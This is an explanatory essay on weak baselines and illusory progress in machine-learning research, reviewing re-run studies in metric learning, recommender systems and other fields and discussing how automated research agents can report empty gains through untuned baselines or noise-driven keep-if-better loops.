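# Weak baselines and illusory progress in machine-learning research, and what they imply for research agents

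## What a baseline is, and how a reported gain can be empty

In machine-learning research, a baseline is the existing or simple method against which researchers compare a new one. They typically claim that the new method scores higher than the baseline on some task, and the reported gain is the difference between the two scores. That gain can be large because the new method does well or because the baseline does badly. A comparison has a weak baseline when researchers leave out an old or simple method, use an outdated version of it, implement it badly, or tune it less carefully than their own.

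Several groups have tested such claims by re-running published methods and baselines under one fair protocol. In these reality-check studies the gains often shrank or vanished, as Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) for a family of image-matching methods. Research agents are language-model systems that propose, code, run and report machine-learning experiments with little human help. An agent that compares its idea with a weak baseline will report an empty gain just as a person would, and it can do so hundreds of times in a weekend. The reality-check studies might serve as a template for automated audits, in which software or other agents do most of the work of checking a research claim, using the code, the logs and fresh runs.

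### From an idea to a results table

A hypothetical paper proposes a new loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a network's answers are, for software that sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased. During training, the software shows the network labeled photographs and adjusts its weights, the network's internal numbers, to reduce the loss. Training does not adjust the hyperparameters, which include the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the number of photographs per step, and weight decay (the strength of the penalty on large weights). The researchers have to choose these, mostly by trying a setting, looking at the score and trying another. The tuning budget is the number of settings they try or the compute they use to try them.

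To do this honestly, the authors split their photographs into three sets. They train the network on the training set, use the validation set to choose between settings, and use the test set only at the end, to measure the final choice. They need a separate test set because the chosen setting scored best partly by happening to suit the validation photographs, so its validation score overstates how well it works. The test set played no part in the choice, so the test score doesn't have this bias.

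A model's score also depends on chance. The weights start at random values and training uses the photographs in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores, and the spread of those scores is the noise floor. A difference well inside the noise floor is weak evidence that one method is better. Comparisons between research agents have the same problem. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) ranks several agents over 18 tasks and three seeds, but the margins between the leaders are small relative to the seed-level error, so their order is weak evidence of which agent is best.

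Researchers may also run an ablation, which means removing one component of the new method and measuring again. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that papers too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, when a single change may account for the whole gain. They also granted that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can take too much computation to be practical. Moreover, an ablation compares the new method with a reduced version of itself, often at hyperparameters that suit the full version, so a paper can report careful ablations and still use a baseline that nobody tuned.

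The leaf paper reports 81.0 percent with the old loss and 84.1 percent with the new one. The table below adds two rows for experiments that were never run for the paper.

| Loss function | Hyperparameters | Settings tried | Test accuracy, mean of 5 seeds (%) | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | defaults | 1 | 81.0 | yes |
| Old | tuned | 40 | 84.0 | no |
| New | defaults | 1 | 81.2 | no |
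| New | tuned | 40 | 84.1 | yes |

Tuning the old loss recovers 3.0 points of the published 3.1-point gain. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is about 0.25, so the remaining 0.1 is no evidence for the new loss. Both numbers in the paper were correct, and the final leaf classifier was better than the original, but it was a mistake to credit the new loss function for the improvement.

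The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as "an experimental control". The paper's comparison went wrong as a control because two things changed between its rows and the paper named only one. The textbook asks researchers to tune a baseline with at least as much care and compute as the new method, and to state the budget, for example 30 validation runs for every algorithm. It also warns of the opposite error, in which an unfair baseline can make a good method look weak.

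### Five ways to get an empty gain

The leaf paper had an untuned baseline. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) describes the same pattern in image classification with small datasets, where researchers usually tuned their own methods but trained the baselines with default settings that had worked on large datasets. A tuned baseline beat the published versions by large margins, though the datasets and training procedures did not match exactly, so the margins are only a rough indication. Readers often cannot spot the problem. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found no information about baseline tuning in 78 percent of cases, and no article that gave the best hyperparameters for its baselines. Some researchers may have tuned their baselines without reporting it, but they would have had the values, so it is odd that none published them. Under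 reporting standards such as *REFORMS* (2023), researchers are therefore expected to describe how they trained and optimized the baselines as well as the new model.

A second possibility is that the gain comes from a change to the backbone, the main network on which a method builds, or to the data pipeline, the steps that crop, clean and vary the data before training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reprints a results table from a paper about a new loss function and adds a column showing which network each method used. The new loss scored 72.7 with ResNet50, and the runner-up scored 69.5 with GoogleNet, an older network. Some of the 3.2-point difference may come from the loss and some from the network, but nobody can tell from the table how much each contributed.

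Researchers can also tune on the test set, and sometimes the way a benchmark is used makes this routine. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that researchers use the validation set of ImageNet, a large image collection, as their test set, so they make design choices on the same images they use for evaluation. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) reports a comparison that combined test-set selection with unequal compute. It compared its own system with two others for AutoML, the automatic search for good models and settings, and gave all three the same nominal time budget. The other two treated the budget as a hard limit on running time, while the paper's own system used it only as a condition on its loop. The flawed comparison produced extreme p-values, but the paper notes that an extreme p-value does not show whether the right quantity was measured.

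Reporting only the best seed can also produce an empty gain. Suppose the leaf researchers run the new loss with ten seeds and report the highest score, but run the old loss only once. The new loss will probably score higher even if the two are equally good. This is selection bias, the overstatement that comes from reporting the best of several noisy scores as if it were typical. It grows with the number of runs and with the noise floor.

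Lastly, a paper may leave out a simple method that would have done as well. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) cites studies in which many deep-learning papers compared their methods only with other deep-learning methods, although these did no better than simpler baselines. It suggests that one reason is that researchers reuse earlier experimental designs, including weak baselines, without questioning them. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends a random baseline in most cases. For a new tuning algorithm, this would be random search with two, four or ten times the budget, which expresses the algorithm's benefit in an easily understood unit. The workflow in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) uses a language model to build simple, constrained models and test whether they reach the scores of new deep-learning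 methods.

### The loop of a research agent

A research agent goes through much the same steps as the leaf researchers, but repeats them faster. A simple example is autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, lists its parts: one file that the agent may edit, one metric to improve and a fixed time for each experiment. The agent proposes and writes a change to the code that trains a small language model, runs the training and reads the score. It then keeps or discards the change, records the outcome and starts again. Over two days, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, these changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11 percent.

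*Beneath the Diff* (2026) gives examples of an agent's edits in such a loop. At iteration 14 the agent changed a setting of the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the weights. At iteration 27 it replaced one normalization layer with another, and at iteration 39 it gave the model longer stretches of text, but fewer at a time. The leaf paper would class these as a hyperparameter change, an architecture change and a data-pipeline change. The loop's own baseline is the original starting script, and the agent uses its entire tuning budget on changes to that script.

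This is no objection for an engineer who wants faster training, since the script did improve, and the 11 percent gain on a second model is decent evidence that Karpathy's changes were more than luck. It matters when someone asks what caused the improvement. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, which has run optimization loops for years without a language model to propose changes. He replied that one established AutoML technique was far weaker than an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. This is a dispute about a baseline, and in Kahn's account neither side settled it by running both methods on the same budget.

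Autoresearch ends with a log of what worked, but other agents go on to write a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a pipeline that creates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, plots and analyzes the data, and then writes a paper. At that last step, "the score rose after these edits" turns into "this method beats the baseline", and all five faults become possible. Some designs remove part of this risk. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an external evaluator measures the result and the agents only read it. This protects the score but doesn't ensure that the starting recipe was strong.

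### The human record as a prior

Studies of human papers can serve as a prior for judging agents' claims, which is an expectation that a reader holds before looking at a particular case and revises afterwards. In another invented example, a reader expects half of all claimed gains of some kind to be empty, then sees from a log that both methods had the same tuning budget. If this is true of 60 percent of real gains and 10 percent of empty ones, then 30 real and 5 empty gains out of 100 claims would have equal budgets. The chance that this gain is real therefore rises from one in two to six in seven.

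The prior is loose. Researchers tend to run reality checks in fields they already suspect, so the share of empty gains there may exceed the share in machine learning generally. Agents also work under different conditions from people. An agent needs compute to tune a baseline but isn't put off by the tedium, which ought to help. But it also makes far more comparisons than a person does, and each one is a chance to pick a lucky score. Where there is evidence about agents themselves, it should replace the prior.

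### Three routes to the same fault

An untuned baseline in an agent's paper could have come about in at least three ways, and readers can rarely tell which from the paper alone.

The agent may have learned the habit of neglecting baselines from its training text, which includes machine-learning papers. If researchers commonly tune their own method and leave the baseline on its default settings, the model may plan experiments the same way. Positive-result bias, the tendency to write up and publish successes more often than failures, could add to this by giving the model few examples of ideas that failed. To test for the habit, an experimenter has to rule out the other explanations by asking a model to design or judge a comparison, without giving it flawed code or a score to raise, and checking how it treats the baseline. The remedy would be instruction or further training.

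The agent may instead have copied a weak baseline from a paper or its code. Many agents start from such material. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) has humans select a baseline paper and give the agent its text and code, because agents still reproduce published work too unreliably to do this step alone. Each of the 18 tasks in *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, also builds on a recognized baseline in a public codebase. Even a careful agent could inherit flaws from its starting material. Musgrave and colleagues describe a similar problem among human researchers in metric learning, who kept citing low scores from a flawed implementation. To detect an inherited weakness, reviewers can trace where the baseline's code and number came from and check whether the claimed gain shrinks when the same agent starts from a stronger version. The remedy is to repair the baseline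 and re-run it.

The third route is the loop itself, which rewards a higher score whatever its cause. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent in such a loop makes hundreds of consecutive decisions with no human watching. Suppose it makes 100 edits that have no effect, each run gets a new seed, and the loop keeps any edit that beats the best score so far. Counting the starting script as the first run, the second has a one-in-two chance of being the best yet, the third one in three, and so on. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 is about 4.2, so noise alone will produce roughly four improvements and a rising curve in the log. An experimenter can check for this by planting edits known to do nothing and counting how many the loop keeps, or by rescoring the kept edits on fresh seeds and untouched data.

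The remedy for that is a stricter rule for keeping edits, such as requiring a win across several new seeds. Better habits and a repaired baseline would not be enough, because lucky edits accumulate from a strong starting script too. Gains over an untuned baseline can still pass this rule, since they can be perfectly repeatable. In the leaf example, the new loss would beat the untuned old one by about three points on almost any set of seeds.

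## Re-running published methods: metric learning and recommender systems

Testing whether a gain over an untuned baseline is real requires tuning the baseline and running the comparison again. The best-documented re-runs of this kind are in metric learning and recommender systems. In metric learning, Musgrave and colleagues retrained fourteen methods under one protocol. The groups that checked recommender systems mostly kept the original papers' protocols and concentrated on tuning the older methods.

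### Metric learning and its two oldest losses

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in space. Images of the same class should lie close together and images of different classes far apart. A shop could let customers search its catalog with a photograph by embedding the photograph and returning the nearest catalog images. Researchers test the network on classes that were not in its training data. For example, they might train it on a hundred species of birds and test how well it groups photographs of another hundred by species.

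The contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, works on pairs of images:

L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here d_p is the distance between two images of the same class, d_n is the distance between two images of different classes, and [x]₊ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Many implementations set m_pos to 0. If m_neg is 0.5, training pulls any two photographs of the same species together and pushes photographs of different species apart until the distance between them is 0.5. The same thresholds apply to every pair, although some species look much more alike than others.

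The triplet loss, from the same year, avoids fixed distances. It takes an anchor image, a positive of the same class and a negative of another class:

L = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The triplet loss is zero when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin m. If the positive is at distance 0.4 and the negative at 0.6, the triplet contributes nothing with a margin of 0.1. With a margin of 1, it contributes 0.8, and training keeps changing a network that already ranks these images correctly.

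### What varied between the published comparisons

Later papers claimed large gains over both losses. Musgrave and colleagues checked the papers and their code and found that much besides the loss had changed. Networks in this field start with weights pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, and their accuracy before any metric learning varies. On Cars196, a set of car photographs, GoogleNet at this stage finds a nearest image of the right class for 33.9 percent of queries, compared with 46.9 percent for BN-Inception, a later version of that network. A paper that switched from GoogleNet to BN-Inception could therefore begin 13 percentage points ahead, although further training may close some of the gap.

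Papers also used embeddings of different sizes, and larger embeddings score higher. Most papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but the code for some recent ones used a more varied method, which helps prevent overfitting. One 2019 paper omitted a step that was in its code, freezing the network's batch-normalization layers. According to a note in the code, this added 2 points on CUB200, a set of bird photographs.

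The usual accuracy measures hid differences as well. Recall@1 records only whether the nearest image belongs to the right class. If a query has ten correct images in the database, a system that gets only its first result right scores 100 percent, the same as a system that gets all ten right. Musgrave and colleagues preferred MAP@R, which looks at the first R results, where R is the number of correct images. At each rank with a correct result, it takes the share of results so far that are correct, and it divides the sum of these shares by R. With ten correct images, a system that is right only at ranks 1 and 2 scores (1 + 1)/10, or 20 percent, while one that is right only at ranks 1 and 10 scores (1 + 2/10)/10, or 12 percent. On another popular measure, normalized mutual information, an untrained GoogleNet scored 81.2 on Stanford Online Products because that dataset has about 20,000 classes.

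Most papers had no validation set. They trained on half of the classes, tested on the other half at regular intervals, and reported the best test accuracy.

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the old losses' low scores to a flawed implementation in a 2016 paper. Its code drew only N/2 pairs for the contrastive loss and N/3 triplets for the triplet loss from a batch of N images. A batch of 32 images, four from each of eight classes, contains 496 pairs and 2,688 valid triplets, but this code would use only 16 pairs and 10 triplets. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value tends to be about 0.1.

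### One protocol for fourteen methods

For their own comparison, Musgrave and colleagues fixed almost everything except the loss. Every run used BN-Inception, 128-dimensional embeddings, batches of 32 images, the same cropping, and the same optimizer and learning rate for the network. They kept half of the classes for the final test, as earlier papers had done, and used the other half for four-fold cross-validation, training on three parts and validating on the fourth in rotation.

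The group tuned every loss equally, trying 50 settings for each. A Bayesian search chose the settings, using the scores so far to pick the next one. They kept the setting with the best average validation score, repeated the training ten times with it, and reported average test scores with 95 percent confidence intervals. Cross-validation produces four networks, so they scored the networks separately and also joined the four embeddings into one. The table gives precision at 1 (also called recall at 1) for the joined embeddings.

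| Dataset | Contrastive, 2006 (%) | Triplet, 2006 (%) | Best later method (%) | Its relative gain over contrastive | Its relative gain over triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 | −0.6% | 5.4% |
| Cars196 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Many of the published papers had claimed relative gains of more than 100 percent over the contrastive loss and close to 50 percent over the triplet loss. The table favors the later methods, because it reports only the best of the twelve on each dataset. Two of the strongest, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition. Metric-learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons, although the losses are not specific to faces.

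Musgrave and colleagues concluded that the real improvements were "marginal at best", which is a little harsh. On Cars196, the best later loss raised MAP@R from 24.9 to 28.1, a relative gain of 13 percent, with confidence intervals of at most half a point either way. These intervals cover only repeated training with one chosen setting, not the luck involved in finding that setting. Even so, some of the later losses are probably better on that dataset, though the claim that they doubled the accuracy of the old ones no longer holds.

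A shared protocol can handicap a method designed for a different setup, as it did with FastAP. This loss is meant to improve the ranking of images within each batch, which is hard to do with only 32 of them, and it came near the bottom on CUB200. When Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size to 256, FastAP improved a lot and matched the other methods, whose results hardly changed. The small batches therefore explain FastAP's low rank, but the published gains remain unsupported, because FastAP did no better than the other methods even at a batch size that suited it. Researchers whose method needs large batches can say so and give the baselines large batches too.

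The network's learning rate is a weaker part of the protocol. Musgrave and colleagues chose it along with the optimizer and used the same value throughout, so their search could not find a better one for a loss that needed it. The range of the search also affects the comparison. According to Musgrave and colleagues, a study by Roth and colleagues from the same year used small grids around the values in the original papers. Musgrave and colleagues searched more broadly and found much smaller differences between losses. A narrow grid favors methods whose published values were already good, and those for the old losses were often poor.

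By 2024 some researchers were using this protocol to test their own new methods. *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (2024) tests its method under both the usual settings and those of Musgrave and colleagues, and reports gains on CUB200 and Cars196 in both. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) reruns several of the strongest losses from the 2020 study and a few newer ones alongside its own, with ten final runs each, but leaves a full recheck of recent losses to future work. These comparisons are better than the field's earlier ones, but in each case the people who ran the baselines were also promoting their own method. Some papers still compare methods built on different networks. A results table in *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (2024) lists a method that used an Inception network beside one that used ResNet50, although it labels every row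 with the network and embedding size, so readers can see the mismatch.

### Neural recommenders and nearest neighbors

Recommender systems pick out items, such as films or articles, that a user is likely to want. Many use collaborative filtering, which relies on records of what all users have watched, bought or rated. To test a system, researchers hide some of each user's choices and check whether the system puts them near the top of its list. Recall is the share of hidden items that appear in the list. The hit rate is the share of users whose single hidden item appears there. NDCG gives more credit for hidden items in higher positions.

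From about 2015, neural networks dominated this research. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 relevant papers with new neural methods. They looked for working code and usable data, wrote to the authors when these were missing, and waited 30 days for an answer. They reproduced seven of the 18.

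They then added simple methods to the original experiments. One of these, an item-based nearest-neighbor method, recommends items similar to those the user already chose. Two items count as similar when the same people chose both:

s = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h)

Each r is a list with one entry per user, and h, the shrink term, reduces the similarity of items that few people chose. The value of h matters a good deal. Suppose two obscure films have the same two viewers and no others. With h at 0, their similarity is 1, higher than the 0.75 of two popular films with 200 viewers each and 150 in common. With h at 10, the obscure pair falls to 0.17 and the popular pair only to 0.71. One of the seven papers had compared its network with this method but left out the shrink term. Another had varied only the number of neighbors.

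Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the shrink term, the number of neighbors and a few other settings with 35 trials for each method and dataset. The table shows one result for each of the seven neural methods.

| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Neural score | Older method | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Pinterest, hit rate at 10 | 0.855 | item nearest neighbor | 0.865 |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision at 10 | 0.308 | item nearest neighbor | 0.333 |
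| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 0.077 | nearest neighbor with article content | 0.184 |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 0.054 | nearest neighbor on article content only | 0.214 |
| NeuMF | MovieLens 1M, hit rate at 10 | 0.712 | SLIM, a linear model | 0.716 |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall at 20 | 0.184 | random walk between users and items | 0.291 |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall at 20 | 0.263 | SLIM, a linear model | 0.255 |

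Six of the seven often lost to simple nearest-neighbor or random-walk methods. Results varied with the dataset and the length of the list, and CVAE and CDL, for example, won in some configurations with lists of 100 items or more. The exception, Mult-VAE, beat all the simple methods by 10 to 20 percent and also beat SLIM on recall. On NDCG, the measure for which the researchers had tuned SLIM, the two were about equal.

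SpectralCF's recall on MovieLens was at first 50 percent above that of the best simple method. That result used a training and test split shared by its inventors, and the test set contained far more of the popular films than a random split would have produced. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits, SpectralCF did no better than a list of the most popular films, the same for every user. On the Epinions dataset, such a popularity list beat CMN and every other personalized method in the comparison.

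In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the work to 26 papers, of which they could reproduce 12. They gave the old methods 50 tuning trials each and added several linear and factorization models. Eight of the 12 neural methods lost to the simplest approaches. Only one, Mult-VAE, clearly beat all the old methods once the added models were included, and it did so on only one dataset. Seven of the 12 papers had also used the test data to decide how long to train. It is unknown how the methods in the other 14 papers would have compared.

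The objection about a handicap has little force here, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran each comparison on the original paper's datasets and with its measures, to check its reported results. They changed the procedure only where they found a fault, such as an odd data split or misuse of test data. Keeping the original datasets means that the results can't be used to rank the neural methods against one another, since the 12 papers used 18 datasets between them.

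The tuning that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did in 2019 is easier to criticize. They searched for new hyperparameters for the old methods but, except for SpectralCF, ran the neural methods with the settings from the original papers. They argued that the inventors of the neural methods had already found those settings for the same data and procedure. That is reasonable, but the inventors may have searched less thoroughly, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues left a new search for the neural methods to later work.

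The re-runs also compared each neural method with several old ones at once. If five methods are equally good and only noise separates them, each comes first only one time in five. Chance could therefore explain why MCRec lost to one old method while beating the other four. It is a much less likely explanation for CMN, which scored below all four personalized baselines on NDCG at 5 on both CiteULike-a and Pinterest. The neural papers had also claimed to improve on the state of the art, and one old method that does equally well is enough to refute that claim, as long as a researcher could have picked it without looking at the test scores.

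The older methods train quickly, so computing time doesn't explain their neglect. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that training on MovieLens 1M took four hours for NeuMF and four minutes for SLIM, which means 50 trials of SLIM take less time than training NeuMF once. Computing time is more of an obstacle for neural baselines, and the researchers suspect that it leads people to copy settings from earlier papers even when the data differ. NeuMF became the standard baseline for later neural methods, so several papers showed progress over a network that had never clearly beaten a linear model.

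### Matrix factorization on MovieLens and Netflix data

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues showed that a systematic search can get better results from an old method. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) showed that people who know such a method well can get even better results from it. The paper studied matrix factorization, which gives every user and every film a list of numbers. The method predicts a rating by taking the dot product of the two lists (multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results), usually with an offset for generous users and popular films. Accuracy is usually measured by root mean square error (RMSE), for which lower is better.

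On MovieLens 10M, a dataset of film ratings, five years of papers had reported steady progress over matrix factorization. But the baseline figures in those papers were inconsistent. RSVD and Biased MF are essentially the same method, yet RSVD was listed with an RMSE of 0.826 and Biased MF with 0.803. Bayesian matrix factorization, which averages over many plausible parameter values, had scored best among factorization methods in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, but its RMSE on MovieLens was among the worst, at 0.820.

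When Rendle and colleagues reran these methods, the ordinary version reached 0.7720, ahead of several of the newer methods. The Bayesian version reached 0.7633, level with the best result then published on this benchmark (0.7634). They then added features known since the Netflix Prize, such as the date of a rating and the list of films each user had rated, which lowered the result to 0.7485. Results from the newer methods had improved by 0.018 over about four years, and adding these old features improved the result by another 0.015.

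The lowest figure is slightly optimistic because the lists of rated films included films from the test set, though not their ratings. This was normal in the Netflix Prize, and Rendle and colleagues found that removing the test-set films from the lists made the results slightly worse. The figure of 0.7633 doesn't depend on this information.

The re-run by Rendle and colleagues showed that the published gaps existed only because people had run the baselines badly. Rendle and colleagues used the scores that the newer methods' inventors had reported, so they did not handicap those methods. Their results do not show that the newer methods were worse, because a score shows only that a method can do at least that well. They granted that the newer methods might also gain from better tuning.

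None of the usual safeguards had revealed this problem. The papers reported hyperparameter searches and significance tests, and others could reproduce their results. One paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, but re-running the baseline changed its published score by 0.056, more than a hundred times as much. The standard deviation measures only how much results vary within one setup, so it could not show that the setup itself was wrong.

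Trying more settings might not have helped either. For the ordinary version, Rendle and colleagues tried only eight combinations of learning rate and regularization (a penalty on large numbers). They knew from the Netflix Prize where good values lay and that longer lists of numbers per user and film usually help. Someone without this experience could try hundreds of settings in the wrong region. Searches also often leave out other choices, such as shuffling the data or the scale of the starting values. This makes the complaint about search ranges more serious, because it applies to the people who check new methods as well as the people who propose them.

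The history of the Netflix Prize supports this. Early entrants ran plain matrix factorization and got an RMSE of 0.93 or more on the validation data. By 2007, one published score on the contest's leaderboard data was 0.9094, and others later brought the same basic method down to 0.8985. That is an improvement of 0.011, from better use of a known method. The leading teams, with all their new ideas combined, took a year to improve from 0.8712 to 0.8616. (Scores on the leaderboard data usually ran about 0.007 lower than on the validation data, so the figure of 0.93 isn't directly comparable.)

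Rendle and colleagues attributed the difference between the two benchmarks to incentives. Netflix contestants wanted a low error and didn't care how they got it, so many people kept improving the old methods. On MovieLens 10M the reward was a publication, and good results from old methods are hard to publish. They proposed having the community tune baselines on standard benchmarks over time, and discouraging authors from running many baselines from scratch for a single paper. That would work well for a popular benchmark, but a new task has no such pool of tuned results to draw on.

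### A dot product against a neural network

*Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) introduced NeuMF and argued that a neural network should replace the dot product. A network can in principle learn any way of combining a user's numbers with an item's, including the dot product, so it seemed that it could only do better. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the original data splits, with the same type of loss and the same way of sampling items. It tuned the dot-product model on a separate validation split and took the network's scores from the 2017 paper. Those scores were probably too high, because the 2017 paper had picked the best training round on the test set.

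The dot product performed best at every embedding size and on every measure, except for one measure on MovieLens at the largest size, where a version of NeuMF that starts from separately trained parts did better. The paper acknowledges that the network might do better with other settings or data, but the comparison already favored the network.

Part of the explanation lies in a small design error. One of the methods in the 2017 paper is almost the same as matrix factorization, except that it multiplies each term of the dot product by a learned weight:

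score = w₁p₁q₁ + w₂p₂q₂ + …

This generalization had scored much worse than the plain dot product in the re-run, although it looks harmless. The regularization penalty applied to the user numbers p and the item numbers q but not to the weights w. If training divides every p and q by 10 and multiplies every w by 100, the scores stay the same but the penalty falls to a hundredth. The penalty, which should limit overfitting, therefore has no real effect. The re-run paper also mentions the more ordinary possibility that this method wasn't tuned well in the 2017 paper.

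They also trained a network on artificial data to learn the dot product directly. With vectors of 128 numbers and 128,000 users, the network's RMSE was still more than 0.02 above that of a true dot product. They had scaled the task to resemble the Netflix data, where a difference of 0.01 is very large. A network that can represent a function in theory may need far more data to learn it than anyone has.

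This paper also shows that a study re-running published methods can itself use a weak baseline. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had included iALS, a form of matrix factorization, and tuned it with 50 trials. Its hit rate on MovieLens 1M was 0.711, barely above NeuMF's 0.709 in the same study. Rendle and colleagues reached 0.729 with their own matrix factorization. The two versions use different losses and training algorithms, so tuning may not explain the whole difference, but the earlier study still judged NeuMF too leniently.

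*Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (Rendle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) retested iALS on four benchmarks where others had reported that it did poorly. With proper tuning, it beat every other method in at least half of the comparisons. A re-run can therefore miss an illusory gain if the people doing it don't know the old method well enough, so a finding that a gain persists is less certain than a finding that it disappears.

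### Re-runs of recommender systems since 2020

The main conference on recommender systems opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, surveyed the 51 papers the track accepted up to 2025. They found better documentation and more openness, but most of the papers relied on the same few datasets, algorithms and evaluation protocols. Authors often added models or measures to the original experiments instead of strictly repeating them. Such additions can be useful, since extra baselines revealed the problems with the neural recommenders, but they make it harder to tell whether the original numbers were right.

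Similar problems have turned up in recommenders that use language models. *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"* (2025) re-ran a system that explains its recommendations in words and found that some baselines outperformed it. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) repeated a method that describes each user's tastes in plain language, but could not repeat two of the original paper's baselines because the official repository has no code for them.

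A published result can be reproduced even when its tuning was faulty. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) re-ran the recommenders in the HuggingBench benchmark with the original configuration files. Two matched all eight published figures to four decimal places, and most of the others came very close. But the tuning software had never applied the learning rates listed for the search. Every run used the default rate from its configuration file, so settings that differed only in learning rate were repeats of the same run. The audit used these repeats to measure noise. For four methods, the repeats agreed to within 0.0008 on every measure, while for a fifth, HCCF, recall ranged from 0.1211 to 0.1275.

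## Re-running published methods: from language models to biology, 2017 to 2026

Researchers have also re-run published methods in language modeling, image generation, graph learning and biology. Many reported gains shrank, so the problem is not limited to metric learning and recommender systems. The causes were more varied than in those two fields, and included a bug in shared software. Several gains survived, some of them large.

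### Earlier re-runs, 2017 to 2020

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Researchers used it for language modeling, the task of predicting the next word, and then began to propose more elaborate replacements. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, to train a program to design their network's cell, the part that repeats at every word.

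In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis and colleagues used automatic tuning to compare the LSTM with the machine-designed cell and another recent design. The LSTM came out ahead and set new records on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 benchmarks. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reports much the same result with a different optimizer. Its LSTM improved on the best earlier perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by about 1 point on the Penn Treebank and 0.1 on WikiText-2. Two groups using different training methods are unlikely to have made the same mistake, so the newer designs probably owed their earlier lead to badly tuned LSTMs. The machine-designed cell is therefore an early example of an automated search whose apparent success depended on a weak baseline.

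Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce images by training one network to make fakes and another to detect them. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, found that most versions could reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. None of the versions they tested consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, an early and simple one. They suggested that extra computing and tuning might explain improvements credited to new algorithms. Later GANs do differ from one another. *StudioGAN* (2022), which presents a software library that can build 30 existing GANs from shared parts, reported that StyleGAN2 tends to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN. This trade-off doesn't settle which design is better.

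In domain generalization, researchers train a model on several kinds of data, such as scans from three hospitals, and test it on another kind, such as scans from a fourth. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine algorithms on seven datasets. Plain training, which minimizes the average loss over all the training data, matched the best results when implemented carefully.

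Fair tuning is hard in this field because a researcher who chooses settings using scans from the fourth hospital is no longer treating that hospital as unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that an algorithm is incomplete until its inventors explain how to choose its settings. The special methods may also have a real disadvantage, because many add a penalty to the loss to encourage generalization. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that this penalty can make a network fit its training data worse, which also hurts its accuracy on new domains.

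### The learning rate of AdamW

For years, most developers have used the AdamW optimizer for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. The inventors of newer optimizers often claimed to reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) traced many of these claims to one weak baseline. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, a model with 100 million parameters trained about twice as fast. An optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore have shown a twofold speed-up over the GPT-3 settings.

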